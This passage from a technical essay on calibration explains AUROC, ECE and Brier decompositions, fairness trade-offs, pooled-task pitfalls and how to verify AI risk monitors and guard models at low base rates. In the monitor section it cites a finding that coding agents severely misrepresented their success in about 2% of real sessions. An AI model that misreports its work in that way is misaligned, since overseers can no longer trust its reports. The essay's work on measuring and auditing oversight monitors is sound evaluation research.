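| English questions used | African minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | −0.216 |
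| Only the hardest, until accuracy matches | +0.024 |
| All, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.048 |
| Equal English difficulty | −0.157 |

The gap nearly disappears when harder questions lower the English accuracy, because English confidence is also poor at ranking answers to hard questions. On the hardest tenth of questions, ranked by the error rates of more than 5,000 other models, English AUROC was only 0.54. It would have stayed at 0.82 if the likelihoods p(f|x) had been fixed. For these models, a change in difficulty changes p(f|x), so the prior-odds correction would not be enough.

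The last row compares the languages within groups of questions of equal English difficulty. Between 54% and 91% of the original gap remained, depending on the difficulty score and the weighting. But the models also answered the African-language questions less accurately at almost every level of English difficulty, and the AUROC gap closely followed the accuracy gap across models and levels, with a correlation of 0.86. The comparison therefore does not show whether the models' confidence is weaker in African languages or the questions are harder for them in those languages. Grimbly recommends publishing both the raw gap and a difficulty-adjusted one.

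The raw gap affects users whatever its cause. If a model answered only when it was most confident, it could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions while keeping its error rate at the English level. If its confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could answer 50.8%. Recalibrating each language separately lowered the ECE on African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could answer stayed almost the same because recalibration did not change the ranking.

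### Groups with different base rates

The likelihood condition also limits what one system can achieve for two groups at once. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups.

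Both findings can be true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects them with one equation:

false-alarm rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × hit rate

This is the likelihood condition for a yes-or-no flag, with the reported probability replaced by precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and the hit rate were both 65% for both groups, the false-alarm rate would have to be 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. Two groups with different base rates and equal precision cannot have both the same hit rate and the same false-alarm rate, unless the flag is perfect or never catches anyone who reoffends.

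*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for probabilities. Three conditions can all hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect: the reports are calibrated within each group, the average report for people with the event is the same in both groups, and the average report for people without the event is also the same in both groups.

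The proof is short. If a group's reports are calibrated, their average equals its base rate:

π f₁ + (1 − π) f₀ = π

Rearranging gives

f₀ / (1 − f₁) = π/(1 − π)

If f₁ and f₀ are the same in both groups, so is the left side, and the base rates must be equal. The only exception is when f₁ = 1 and f₀ = 0, where the left side is undefined and every report is correct. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

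The same constraint applies to a language model's confidence in different languages. In Grimbly's study, one Qwen2.5 model answered 69% of questions correctly in English and 34% in African languages. If its confidence were calibrated in both cases and averaged 0.8 for right answers, it would have to average about 0.45 for wrong answers in English and 0.10 for wrong answers in the African languages. With right answers still averaging 0.8, the model could meet a requirement for equal average confidence on wrong answers in every language only by being miscalibrated in at least one.

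The theorems do not show which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues against using equal false-alarm rates as a standard of fairness. When base rates differ between groups, their distributions of true risk must also differ, whatever information the predictor uses. A gap in false-alarm rates therefore does not show that the scores are less informative for one group. In the paper's COMPAS example, ignoring observable differences between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants lowers their false-alarm rate. The two groups' rates become equal only when the scores for Black defendants are barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57.

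## Testing across tasks without mistaking easy tasks for skill

Test sets for language models usually combine many tasks, and a model may get 90% right on one task and 30% on another. If a tester pools all the answers in one joint distribution, a model that can only tell easy tasks from hard ones will seem able to recognize which of its answers are right.

Suppose a test has two equally large tasks, and a model's accuracy is 0.9 on the easy task and 0.3 on the hard one. The model reports a probability of 0.9 for every answer on the easy task and 0.3 for every answer on the hard one.

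| | Easy task | Hard task | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

Within each task, the reports carry no information about which answers are right. The pooled skill score is positive only because pooling makes the reference forecaster worse. The pooled forecaster reports 0.6 for every answer and has a Brier score of 0.24, whereas the separate reference forecasters reported 0.9 and 0.3, as the model did.

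AUROC rises because 69% of the comparisons now pair a right answer from one task with a wrong answer from the other. In nearly all of these, the right answer comes from the easy task and has the higher reported probability. The other 31% pair answers from the same task and are ties.

### The same effect in weather forecasts

Weather services pool forecasts from many places, and *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) shows how this can go wrong, using an imaginary planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. The daily maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of α on one island and −α on the other. Each forecast consists of 100 random draws from the local distribution, and the event being forecast is a maximum temperature above zero.

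The forecasts have no skill on either island. But when Hamill and Juras pooled 40,000 simulated days from each island, three scores rose as α increased: the Brier skill score, a skill score based on AUROC, and the equitable threat score, which measures yes-or-no forecasts by their hits beyond those expected by chance. With α = 1, the event happens on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. The pooled AUROC is then 0.84 and the Brier skill score about 0.46. Such inflated scores also make forecasters harder to compare, because good and mediocre ones all seem excellent.

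Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of precipitation in a day, for 25 winters across the contiguous United States. The pooled equitable threat score was 0.415. When they grouped locations into six classes by how often such precipitation occurs, scored each class separately and averaged the results, the score fell to about 0.28.

Their main remedy is this separate scoring. Another is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median, though they note that this may not answer the researcher's question. Similarly, a tester could ask whether an answer scores above the model's median for its task, but most users want to know whether the answer is correct.

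They also recommend checking that forecasts based only on local base rates get a skill score of zero. For a language model, the tester can replace every reported probability with the model's accuracy on that task and recompute the pooled scores. If the model's pooled AUROC was 0.85 and the replacements get 0.81, differences between tasks could account for most of the apparent discrimination.

### When recognizing a hard task is useful

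A model's report of 0.3 on a hard task is still useful, since many models would have reported 0.9 on both that task and an easy one. How much this matters depends on the decision the report informs.

Suppose the test has 500 answers from each task, with 50 errors on the easy task and 350 on the hard one, and people have time to check half of the 1,000 answers. Checking the half with the lowest reported probabilities finds 350 of the 400 errors, while checking at random would find about 200. Recognizing the hard task is therefore useful for dividing work between a model and people, and the pooled AUROC reflects this. But someone who uses the model only for the easy task and checks half of its answers will find about 25 of the 50 errors, whether or not they use the reports to choose which answers to check. To decide which answers to accept within one task, they need the AUROC for that task.

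Even for routing, the reports add nothing if the operator already knows which task each request belongs to and how accurate the model is on that task. The right reference is a forecaster who knows what the user knows before seeing the report. A company that processes one kind of form should compare the model's reports with a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy on that form. A chat service that receives unlabeled requests can reasonably use the model's accuracy pooled across tasks instead.

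The pooled score also depends on the mix of tasks. If 90% of the questions came from the easy task, the pooled AUROC would be 0.70 instead of 0.81, even though the model's behavior on each task would be unchanged. A tester evaluating routing needs a mix that resembles the one in use.

These considerations also determine how finely to split the data into tasks. If every question were its own task, a system could show skill only by distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. That would be too strict for most purposes, because users rarely know in advance how hard each question is.

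### Errors that cancel

Pooling can also make a system look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model reports 0.8 and 0.6 equally often on each of two equally large tasks:

| Report | Share correct, task A | Share correct, task B | Share correct, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The model is underconfident by 0.1 on task A and overconfident by 0.1 on task B. Its ECE is 0.10 on each task but zero when the tester pools the two tasks. Adding 0.1 to the reports on task A and subtracting 0.1 from those on task B would lower the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.19. No correction that uses only the report could lower the score, because the pooled reports are already perfectly calibrated.

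Forecasts that give a range instead of a probability have the same weakness. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval score* that 90% intervals can contain the outcome 90% of the time overall even if they are too narrow in some circumstances and too wide in others.

### Searching for hidden regions of miscalibration

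Splitting the data exposes these errors only if the split separates overconfident cases from underconfident ones, and the available task labels may not do that. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method that learns the split from the data:

1. Subtract the report from the outcome in each case. The average of these residuals is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident.
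2. Give the model's activations at the last token of the prompt to a small neural network, which assigns each case a position in a new space.
3. Estimate the miscalibration at each position by averaging the residuals of training cases, with nearer cases counting more.
4. Train the small network to make the squares of these averages as large as possible.

When overconfident and underconfident cases lie close together, their residuals cancel, so the training moves them apart. It also penalizes positions with too few neighbors, because otherwise the network could isolate every case, and each average would reproduce one random outcome.

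Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tried the method on synthetic data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The pooled reliability curve looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true miscalibration in new cases.

They then tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. Three of the four data sets contained multiple-choice questions, and in the fourth, the models had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The reports came from token probabilities. For each of the 48 combinations of model and data set, the researchers used the method to find an overconfident region and an underconfident one, then compared the calibration error in the worse region with the error over all cases. They measured both errors with a smoothed version of ECE.

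On held-out cases, the worse region had a higher error than the whole data set in 80% of the 48 combinations. The difference was at least 0.06 in 18 of them, and in those 18 the worse region contained 41% of the cases on average.

A search for bad regions can find them by chance, so the researchers repeated it on six combinations after shuffling the outcomes used for training. In all six, the difference was larger without shuffling. It ranged from 0.049 to 0.135 without shuffling and from 0 to 0.063 with it.

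This check does not show that the errors depend on anything besides the reported probability. A region might consist mainly of cases with high reported probabilities, where the model is most overconfident. Even with shuffled outcomes, residuals are lower on average where reported probabilities are higher, so the method can still sort cases by reported probability. That may be why some of the shuffled differences were well above zero.

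Comparing two kinds of correction gives better evidence that the models' errors depended on the input as well as the reported probability. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling, which use only the reported probability, reduced the overall error but helped less consistently in the discovered regions, and they often worsened calibration where it had been good. A correction based on the estimated local miscalibration improved both kinds of region without harming the well-calibrated cases.

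The method needs access to activations and a lot of graded data. The data sets had about 12,000 to 193,000 cases, with 80% used for training. Someone testing a closed model with 1,000 graded answers will learn more by splitting the answers by subject, language or question format than by trying to use this method.

### Splitting the score by task

A test across several tasks can proceed in four steps:

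1. Define the tasks before looking at the results, using information that users have before they see a report.
2. Tabulate reports and outcomes for each task, and compute both factorizations from the table.
3. Compute the average gap, reliability, resolution and AUROC for each task.
4. Average these over the tasks, with stated weights, and show the differences between the tasks' base rates separately.

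For the Brier score, the last step has an exact formula. Let w_t be the share of cases from task t and π_t the base rate on that task. Applying Murphy's decomposition within each task and then averaging gives

Brier score = π(1 − π) − Σ w_t (π_t − π)² − Σ w_t resolution_t + Σ w_t reliability_t

The second term is the variance of the base rates between tasks. A forecaster who knows only each task's base rate gets credit for this term in a pooled test, as the first of the two examples shows:

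| | Reports only the task average | Errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Overall uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Variance between tasks | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Resolution within tasks | 0 | 0.01 |
| Reliability within tasks | 0 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The first model's entire skill score of 0.375 is the variance between tasks divided by the overall uncertainty (0.09/0.24). The second model has some resolution within tasks, but its miscalibration cancels the gain.

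Statisticians use a similar method, analysis of variance, to separate differences between groups from differences within them. Allen, Ferro and Kwasniok (2023), in *A conditional decomposition of proper scores*, generalize it to all proper scores, which reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Their decomposition quantifies biases that depend on circumstances, which for weather forecasts might include the season or the location. They applied it to the Brier scores of Swiss forecasts of whether the daily maximum temperature would exceed various thresholds. The results helped them choose what information to add to a statistical correction, which improved the forecasts.

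It is also possible to start with the report and then add the task. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, give a general formula for adding information in stages. Let o_f be the event frequency at report f, and o_ft the frequency at that report within task t. The formula then becomes

Brier score = average of (f − o_f)² + average of (o_f − o_ft)² + average of o_ft(1 − o_ft)

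The first term is the pooled reliability, and the second is how much a user who has a calibrated report could gain by also knowing the task. For the model whose errors cancel, the three terms are 0, 0.01 and 0.19. A large second term is a reason to correct the reports for each task separately.

### Choosing the weights

In a pooled skill score, tasks with more uncertain outcomes have more influence. Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025), in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, split an overall skill score into contributions from subsets of the data. Each contribution is a product of three factors:

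skill = Σ (share of cases) × (reference score on the task / overall reference score) × (skill on the task)

Suppose two equally large tasks have accuracies of 0.50 and 0.98, and the reference forecaster knows both. The reference scores are 0.25 and 0.0196, so the first task has 93% of the weight in the overall skill score. If the model's skill is 0.30 on the first task and zero on the second, its overall skill is 0.28, compared with a simple average of 0.15.

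Hamill and Juras demonstrated this with a second pair of islands. Forecasts were uninformative on the first island and correlated at 0.9 with the temperature on the second. They made the temperature on the second island three times as variable, which raised the frequency of the event there from 3% to 26%. The pooled equitable threat score rose from 0.19 to 0.50, although the second island's score rose only from 0.42 to 0.53 and the first island's stayed near zero.

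Averaging the separate skill scores gives equally large tasks equal influence, but one very negative score could outweigh good results on several other tasks. On the task with 98% accuracy, for example, a Brier score of 0.04 is a skill score of −1.04. It is safer to publish the skill score for each task and use average Brier scores for the overall comparison.

A tester may also want small tasks to count as much as large ones. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) addressed this problem for a US intelligence forecasting tournament. Competitors updated their forecasts daily until each question closed, so a plain average would have given the most influence to questions that stayed open for months. Merkle and Hartman weighted each forecast by 1/(J × n), where J is the number of questions and n is the number of days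 that forecast's question was open.

Murphy's decomposition still works with such weights if every count is replaced by a sum of weights. For the cases with a given report, the observed frequency is then the weight of those where the event happened divided by the weight of them all. The base rate is the same ratio computed over all cases in the test.

Suppose a model answers 900 questions on an easy task and 100 on a hard one. On the easy task, it reports a probability of 0.9 for 600 answers, of which 95% are right, and 0.6 for 300, of which 70% are right. On the hard task, it reports 0.9 for 40 answers, of which 50% are right, and 0.6 for 60, of which 20% are right. Weighting each easy answer by 1/1,800 and each hard answer by 1/200 makes the two tasks count equally.

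| | Answers count equally | Tasks count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Share correct at 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Share correct at 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Reliability | 0.0004 | 0.0304 |
| Resolution | 0.0215 | 0.0404 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1527 | 0.2413 |
| Brier score | 0.1316 | 0.2313 |

When every answer has equal weight, the model looks almost perfectly calibrated, because the easy task dominates and the model's slight underconfidence on it offsets its overconfidence on the hard task. When the tasks have equal weight instead, some miscalibration shows, but it is still understated. The average reliability within the tasks is 0.0825, nearly three times the weighted figure, because errors in opposite directions still cancel in the weighted curve. Reliability should therefore be computed separately for each task before the weights are applied.

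Merkle and Hartman also had to handle questions with different possible outcomes. "Yes" might mean a war in one question and a successful election in another, so the base rate of "yes" had no clear meaning. They repeatedly shuffled the order of the possible outcomes, decomposed the score each time and averaged the results. With only yes-or-no questions, this gives an artificial base rate of about 0.5. Tests of a model's confidence in its answers do not need this step, because "this answer is correct" means the same thing in every task.

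In their example, four systems forecast 76 questions, and the system with the best discrimination had the worst calibration and overall score. The published intervals for differences between systems reflect only the random reordering, not the choice of questions, so the ranking is probably less likely to hold on new questions than the intervals imply.

### Tasks with few cases

Splitting answers by task makes every frequency less certain. In the running example, the expected ECE from chance alone was about 0.017 with 1,000 answers. If those answers came equally from ten tasks, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average within-task ECE of about 0.055. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's second term has a similar bias. With 1,000 answers, 50 tasks and three possible reports, chance alone could add about 0.03 to it, which is more than the resolution of many confidence signals.

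For a small task, the gap between the average report and the accuracy is more reliable than a full calibration curve because it uses all the cases at once. It can still be off by a lot. With 20 answers and an accuracy of 0.7, its standard error is about 0.10. A tester can reduce the effect of chance by moving each task's gap toward the average gap over all tasks:

adjusted gap = average gap + v/(v + s²) × (task's gap − average gap)

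Here v is the variance of the true gaps across tasks, and s is the standard error of a task's observed gap. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a task's observed gap has a standard error of 0.10, the estimate for that task is halfway between its observed gap and the average. If the average is 0.05, an observed gap of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

Small tasks can also be grouped to share a table, as Hamill and Juras did with locations in six classes. Grouping tasks by subject, or by accuracy on separate questions, avoids the false calibration errors that come from grouping them by accuracy in the test itself. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.7 on each of 100 tasks and always reports 0.7. With 20 questions per task, the half of the tasks with the best results will average about 0.78 accuracy and the other half about 0.62. The model will look underconfident on the first half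 and overconfident on the second, although it is perfectly calibrated on every task.

It is also better to compute the reference forecaster's base rate from separate data, as Hamill and Juras point out. A base rate computed from the same 20 answers it is scored on fits them too well, so its Brier score is about 5% too low on average. A model that reports its true accuracy on the task would then seem to have a skill score of about −0.05.

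### What calibration on several tasks can guarantee

A system that is calibrated within every task is also calibrated on any mixture of those tasks. If answers with a report of 0.8 are right 80% of the time on each task, they are right 80% of the time however many come from each. A system that is calibrated only on the pooled questions can become miscalibrated when the mixture changes. If 80% of the questions came from task A in the example of canceling errors, answers with a report of 0.8 would be right 86% of the time, and ECE would rise from zero to 0.06. Even a system that is calibrated within every tested task may be miscalibrated on a new task, or on harder questions from a tested one.

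Sometimes a system cannot tell which task it faces. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, study a single predictor that has to work on several distributions of cases and minimizes its worst expected loss on any of them. They show that the best such predictor is calibrated on the hardest distribution, meaning the one where even the best possible forecasts have the highest loss. On any other distribution,

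calibration error ≤ lowest possible loss on the hardest distribution − lowest possible loss on this one

Suppose a model must give the same report for every answer on the two tasks, where its accuracies are 0.9 and 0.3. A report of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 on both, and any other report would do worse on one of them. The hardest distribution is a mixture of one third easy questions and two thirds hard ones, on which the model's accuracy is 0.5. The report is calibrated on that mixture, but its reliability term is 0.16 on the easy task and 0.04 on the hard one. These equal the formula's limits, 0.25 − 0.09 and 0.25 − 0.21.

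If the operator can identify the task, correcting the reports for each task separately removes these errors. Verma and colleagues contrast their problem with multicalibration, a family of methods that calibrate a predictor on many overlapping groups within one population. They also warn that a guarantee about the worst loss may not help users whose decisions have different consequences. In the example, someone who accepts only answers with a reported probability of at least 0.8 would reject every answer on the easy task, although 90% of them are right.

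## Verifying a risk monitor when the risk is rare

The base rate of harm is usually much lower where a risk monitor is used than where it is tested. Testers enrich their test sets with harmful cases because they need many of them to measure how often a monitor detects harm. In use, perhaps one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, or one agent run in 100,000. At one in 1,000, a tester would have to check about 100,000 random conversations to find 100 harmful ones. Testers therefore usually measure the score distributions for harmful and harmless cases on an enriched test set, estimate the base rate from real traffic, and combine the two with Bayes' rule.

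### One monitor at three base rates

Suppose a monitor gives each case one of three scores, and an operator flags every case that scores 0.90 or more. The operator then flags 90% of harmful cases (the hit rate) and 1% of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). The scores are calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are harmful.

| Score | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio | Share harmful at 1 in 2 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
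|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 89.1% | 0.9% | 99 | 99% | 9.0% | 0.10% |
| 0.90 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 9 | 90% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.09 | 10.0% | 99.0% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The second and third columns are p(f|x), which we assume stays fixed. The last three are p(x|f), which depends on the base rate. A score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of harm on the balanced test set and a 0.9% chance when one case in 1,000 is harmful.

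Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, falls in the same way:

precision = hit rate × π / (hit rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

The share of the monitor's flags that are correct is 99% on the balanced set, 8% when one case in 1,000 is harmful, and 0.09% when one in 100,000 is. At a base rate of one in 1,000, 100 of every 100,000 cases are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of them, along with 999 harmless cases. For half of its flags to be correct at that base rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%. At one in 100,000, it would have to fall to 0.0009%.

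The right base rate depends on what counts as harm. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. At a 2% base rate, the example monitor's precision would be 65%.

Small differences between high scores also matter more when harm is rare. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, the prior-odds correction turns a score of 0.99 into 0.09, 0.999 into 0.50 and 0.9999 into 0.91. If a monitor rounds its scores to two decimals, a case that is probably harmless and one that is almost certainly harmful can both receive a score of 1.00.

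### Why a monitor that always reports zero scores well

If one case in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that reports a probability of zero for every case has an ECE of 0.001, the difference between its average report of 0 and the event frequency of 0.001. Its Brier score is also 0.001, because its squared error is 1 on each harmful case and 0 on all the others.

| Monitor at 1 in 1,000 | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score | AUROC |
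|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports zero | 0.001 | 0.00100 | −0.001 | 0.50 |
| Example, scores from the balanced set | 0.100 | 0.01803 | −17 | 0.95 |
| Example, scores corrected for the base rate | 0 | 0.00092 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

By ECE and Brier score, the useless monitor looks far better than the example monitor with its original scores. With corrected scores, the example monitor does better, but by only 0.00008 in Brier score, even though it detects 90% of harmful cases. The uncertainty term is 0.000999, so no monitor can beat the useless one by more than about 0.001.

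A tester should therefore publish the skill score along with the hit rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. The skill score of 0.08 is low because most flagged cases are harmless, but the monitor may still be worth running.

### Precision measured in three settings

Operators seldom learn how far precision has fallen, because they would need the true outcome of every flagged case. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a detector whose flagged cases can be checked against official records. It uses stock-index futures prices to detect economic announcements. It is not an AI risk monitor, but Bayes' rule applies to it in the same way.

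The detector accepts a time window if the price moves, within two minutes, by more than ten times the standard deviation of one-second moves. This sounds strict, but random moves accumulate. Over 120 seconds, their standard deviation is about 11 times the one-second value, so about 36% of windows without an announcement pass the test. The researchers applied the detector to three sets of windows:

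| Windows searched | Number | Base rate | Detections | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting dates | 140 | 1.00 | 126 | 126 | 1.00 |
| First Fridays, for jobs reports | 200 | 0.82 | 122 | 111 | 0.91 |
| Business days 6–16, for inflation reports | 1,569 | 0.105 | 596 | 109 | 0.18 |

Someone who averaged the first two precisions would expect 0.955 in the third set. The measured value was 0.183, and Bayes' rule predicted 0.177.

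The prediction used the third set's own hit rate, 0.66. Using the average hit rate of the other two sets, 0.79, would have given a prediction of 0.20, which is still close to the true value. The base rate and the false-alarm rate therefore explain nearly all of the drop. The first two sets contained only 36 windows without an announcement, too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. Testing a monitor mostly on harmful cases has the same weakness.

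### Citation checkers at a 2% base rate

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested language models that check bibliographies for fabricated or inaccurate references. In the main test set, 54% of the 1,119 references were faulty. Kim and colleagues estimate that the share in papers submitted to conferences is nearer 2%, and used Bayes' rule to calculate precision there. The same rule gives the precision on the test set:

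| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 92% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 87% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.500 | 0.100 | 86% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 61% | 2.6% |

GPT-5.1 detects far more faulty references than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but at the lower base rate, 24 of every 25 references it flags would be false alarms. The checkers rank in the same order of precision at both base rates because the ranking depends only on the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A low false-alarm rate alone does not ensure high precision. Checking whether each reference's identifier exists had the lowest false-alarm rate, 0.043, but caught only 22% of faulty references, so its precision at a 2%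 base rate would be 9.4%.

The precisions at a 2% base rate are calculated on the assumption that the hit rate and false-alarm rate from the test also hold for real submissions. Kim and colleagues found evidence against this assumption. On references to papers newer than most of the models' training data, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76%. If its hit rate stayed the same, its precision at a 2% base rate would be only 2.2%. Rewording the prompt changed false-alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. The calculated precisions are therefore rough, although the general fall in precision is not in doubt.

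The checkers' calibration also depends on the base rate. On the set where 54% of references were faulty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ECE of the models, 0.041, and about 87% of its flags were right. If only 2% were faulty and its error rates stayed the same, about 10% of its flags would be right, but its confidence in them would not change. Its ECE would then be about 0.22, assuming its average confidence on the original set exactly matched its accuracy for both flagged and accepted references.

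### The base rate behind a guard model's ECE

Guard models are language models that classify prompts or responses as harmful. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an average ECE of 0.0875 for their model, LLaDA-Guard, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. These averages combine several safety benchmarks, so neither measures calibration at a single base rate.

LLaDA-Guard estimates how well a text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe", and the difference between the two estimates is a log likelihood ratio. To convert this ratio to a probability, it explicitly assumes that the two labels are equally common, as they were among its 40,000 training examples. An operator who expects one unsafe case in 1,000 should subtract 6.9 from the log-odds before converting them to a probability. The result still depends on how accurate the model's likelihoods are, which the operator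 would need to check against outcomes.

Comparing ECEs on enriched benchmarks can show which guard model is more overconfident on those benchmarks, but not which model's probabilities will be closer to the truth in ordinary traffic. If one in 1,000 cases were harmful, a guard model that always reported zero would have an ECE of 0.001, far lower than either published average.

Lek and colleagues also used a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Because the set has no harmful cases, it measures the false-alarm rate directly. The rate was 12% for LLaDA-Guard, 20% for the largest Qwen3Guard model and 23% for WildGuard. At a 12% false-alarm rate, even a monitor that caught every harmful case would have a precision of only 0.8% if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful. Ordinary traffic contains fewer misleading prompts, so the actual false-alarm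 rate should be lower, but an operator has to measure it on that traffic.

### Risk estimates on changed data

Some systems are designed to output a calibrated risk instead of a verdict. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a partly written response will become unsafe. They had a language model continue the same opening 16 times, and used the share of continuations that another model judged unsafe as the target for training and testing. On one set of prompts, their method's ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best competing method.

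The paper's Brier score for that set, 0.014, measures squared distance from the estimated share of unsafe continuations rather than from an outcome of 0 or 1, so it is not comparable with the Brier scores elsewhere. Chance variation among 16 continuations can by itself add as much as 0.016, so part of the error may be noise in the estimated shares. The training and test prompts also came from the same three sources. The test is therefore good evidence that the method can learn graded risks, but it provides little evidence about calibration on new kinds of traffic or at a low base rate.

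Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tested transfer to new data more strictly. They trained models on 12 safety and security datasets to estimate whether a guard model's decision was correct, then tested them on a thirteenth, holding out each dataset in turn. The lowest average ECE was 0.206, for decisions by GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The same estimator had an average AUROC of 0.78, so its probabilities were useful for choosing which decisions to check but not for estimating how many were right.

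A changing base rate probably explains part of that miscalibration. On average across the datasets, GPT-OSS-Safeguard correctly classified 94% of harmless cases but only 51% of harmful ones, so its accuracy on a dataset depends heavily on the share of harmful cases. If those rates held when one case in 1,000 was harmful, it would classify 94% of all cases correctly, compared with 69% in the test, but fewer than 1% of the cases it flagged would be harmful.

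The score distributions can also change so much that adjusting for the base rate doesn't help. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of AI-generated images on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them real. It had an AUROC of 0.99 and an ECE of 0.04. On 80 screenshots, its AUROC was indistinguishable from chance. The real and generated faces had been compressed with different settings, so the detector may have relied partly on compression. Eighty images are too few to measure the new AUROC precisely, but they were enough to show that the first result did not hold for screenshots.

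### Harm among the cases nobody checked

Operators usually investigate the cases their monitor flags, because those are the most likely to be harmful. They can then calculate precision but not the hit rate, since the harmful cases that the monitor missed have no labels.

Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 100,000 agent runs, and investigators confirm that 60 of those are harmful. They then check 1,000 random unflagged runs and find no harm. The natural estimate is that the monitor missed nothing. But if 0.3% of the unflagged runs were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time:

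(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

The 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.3% of 99,900 runs, or 300 missed harmful runs. The monitor may have caught all 60 harmful runs or only 60 out of 360, so its hit rate could be as low as 17%.

This range narrows slowly as the audit grows. To show with 95% confidence that the hit rate was at least 50%, investigators would have to check about 4,800 unflagged runs and find no harm. For a hit rate of at least 90%, they would have to check about 35,000.

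### Auditing every score range

If missed cases tend to have middling scores, investigators can find more of them by checking those scores more heavily. They divide the runs into score ranges, choose runs at random within each range, and give every checked run a weight equal to the number of runs in its range divided by the number checked. Here is an invented result for the same 100,000 runs, with 1,000 unflagged runs checked as before:

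| Score | Runs | Checked | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more (flagged) | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 900 | 300 | 12 | 3 | 36 | 4% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 9,000 | 400 | 2 | 22.5 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Below 0.1 | 90,000 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0% |

The estimated total is 141 harmful runs, so the hit rate is about 43%. A simple random audit of 1,000 unflagged runs would have had a 44% chance of finding none of the estimated 81 harmful runs that the monitor missed. The standard error of the estimated number of missed runs is about 32, compared with about 90 for the simple random audit.

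The weighted counts give both factorizations. The last column is the calibration curve, p(x|f). Dividing each estimated number of harmful runs by 141 gives p(f|x=1): 43% of harmful runs score at least 0.9, 26% score from 0.5 to 0.9, and 32% score from 0.1 to 0.5. Without the weights, the audit would greatly overestimate the frequency of harm, because the investigators deliberately checked a larger share of the high-scoring runs.

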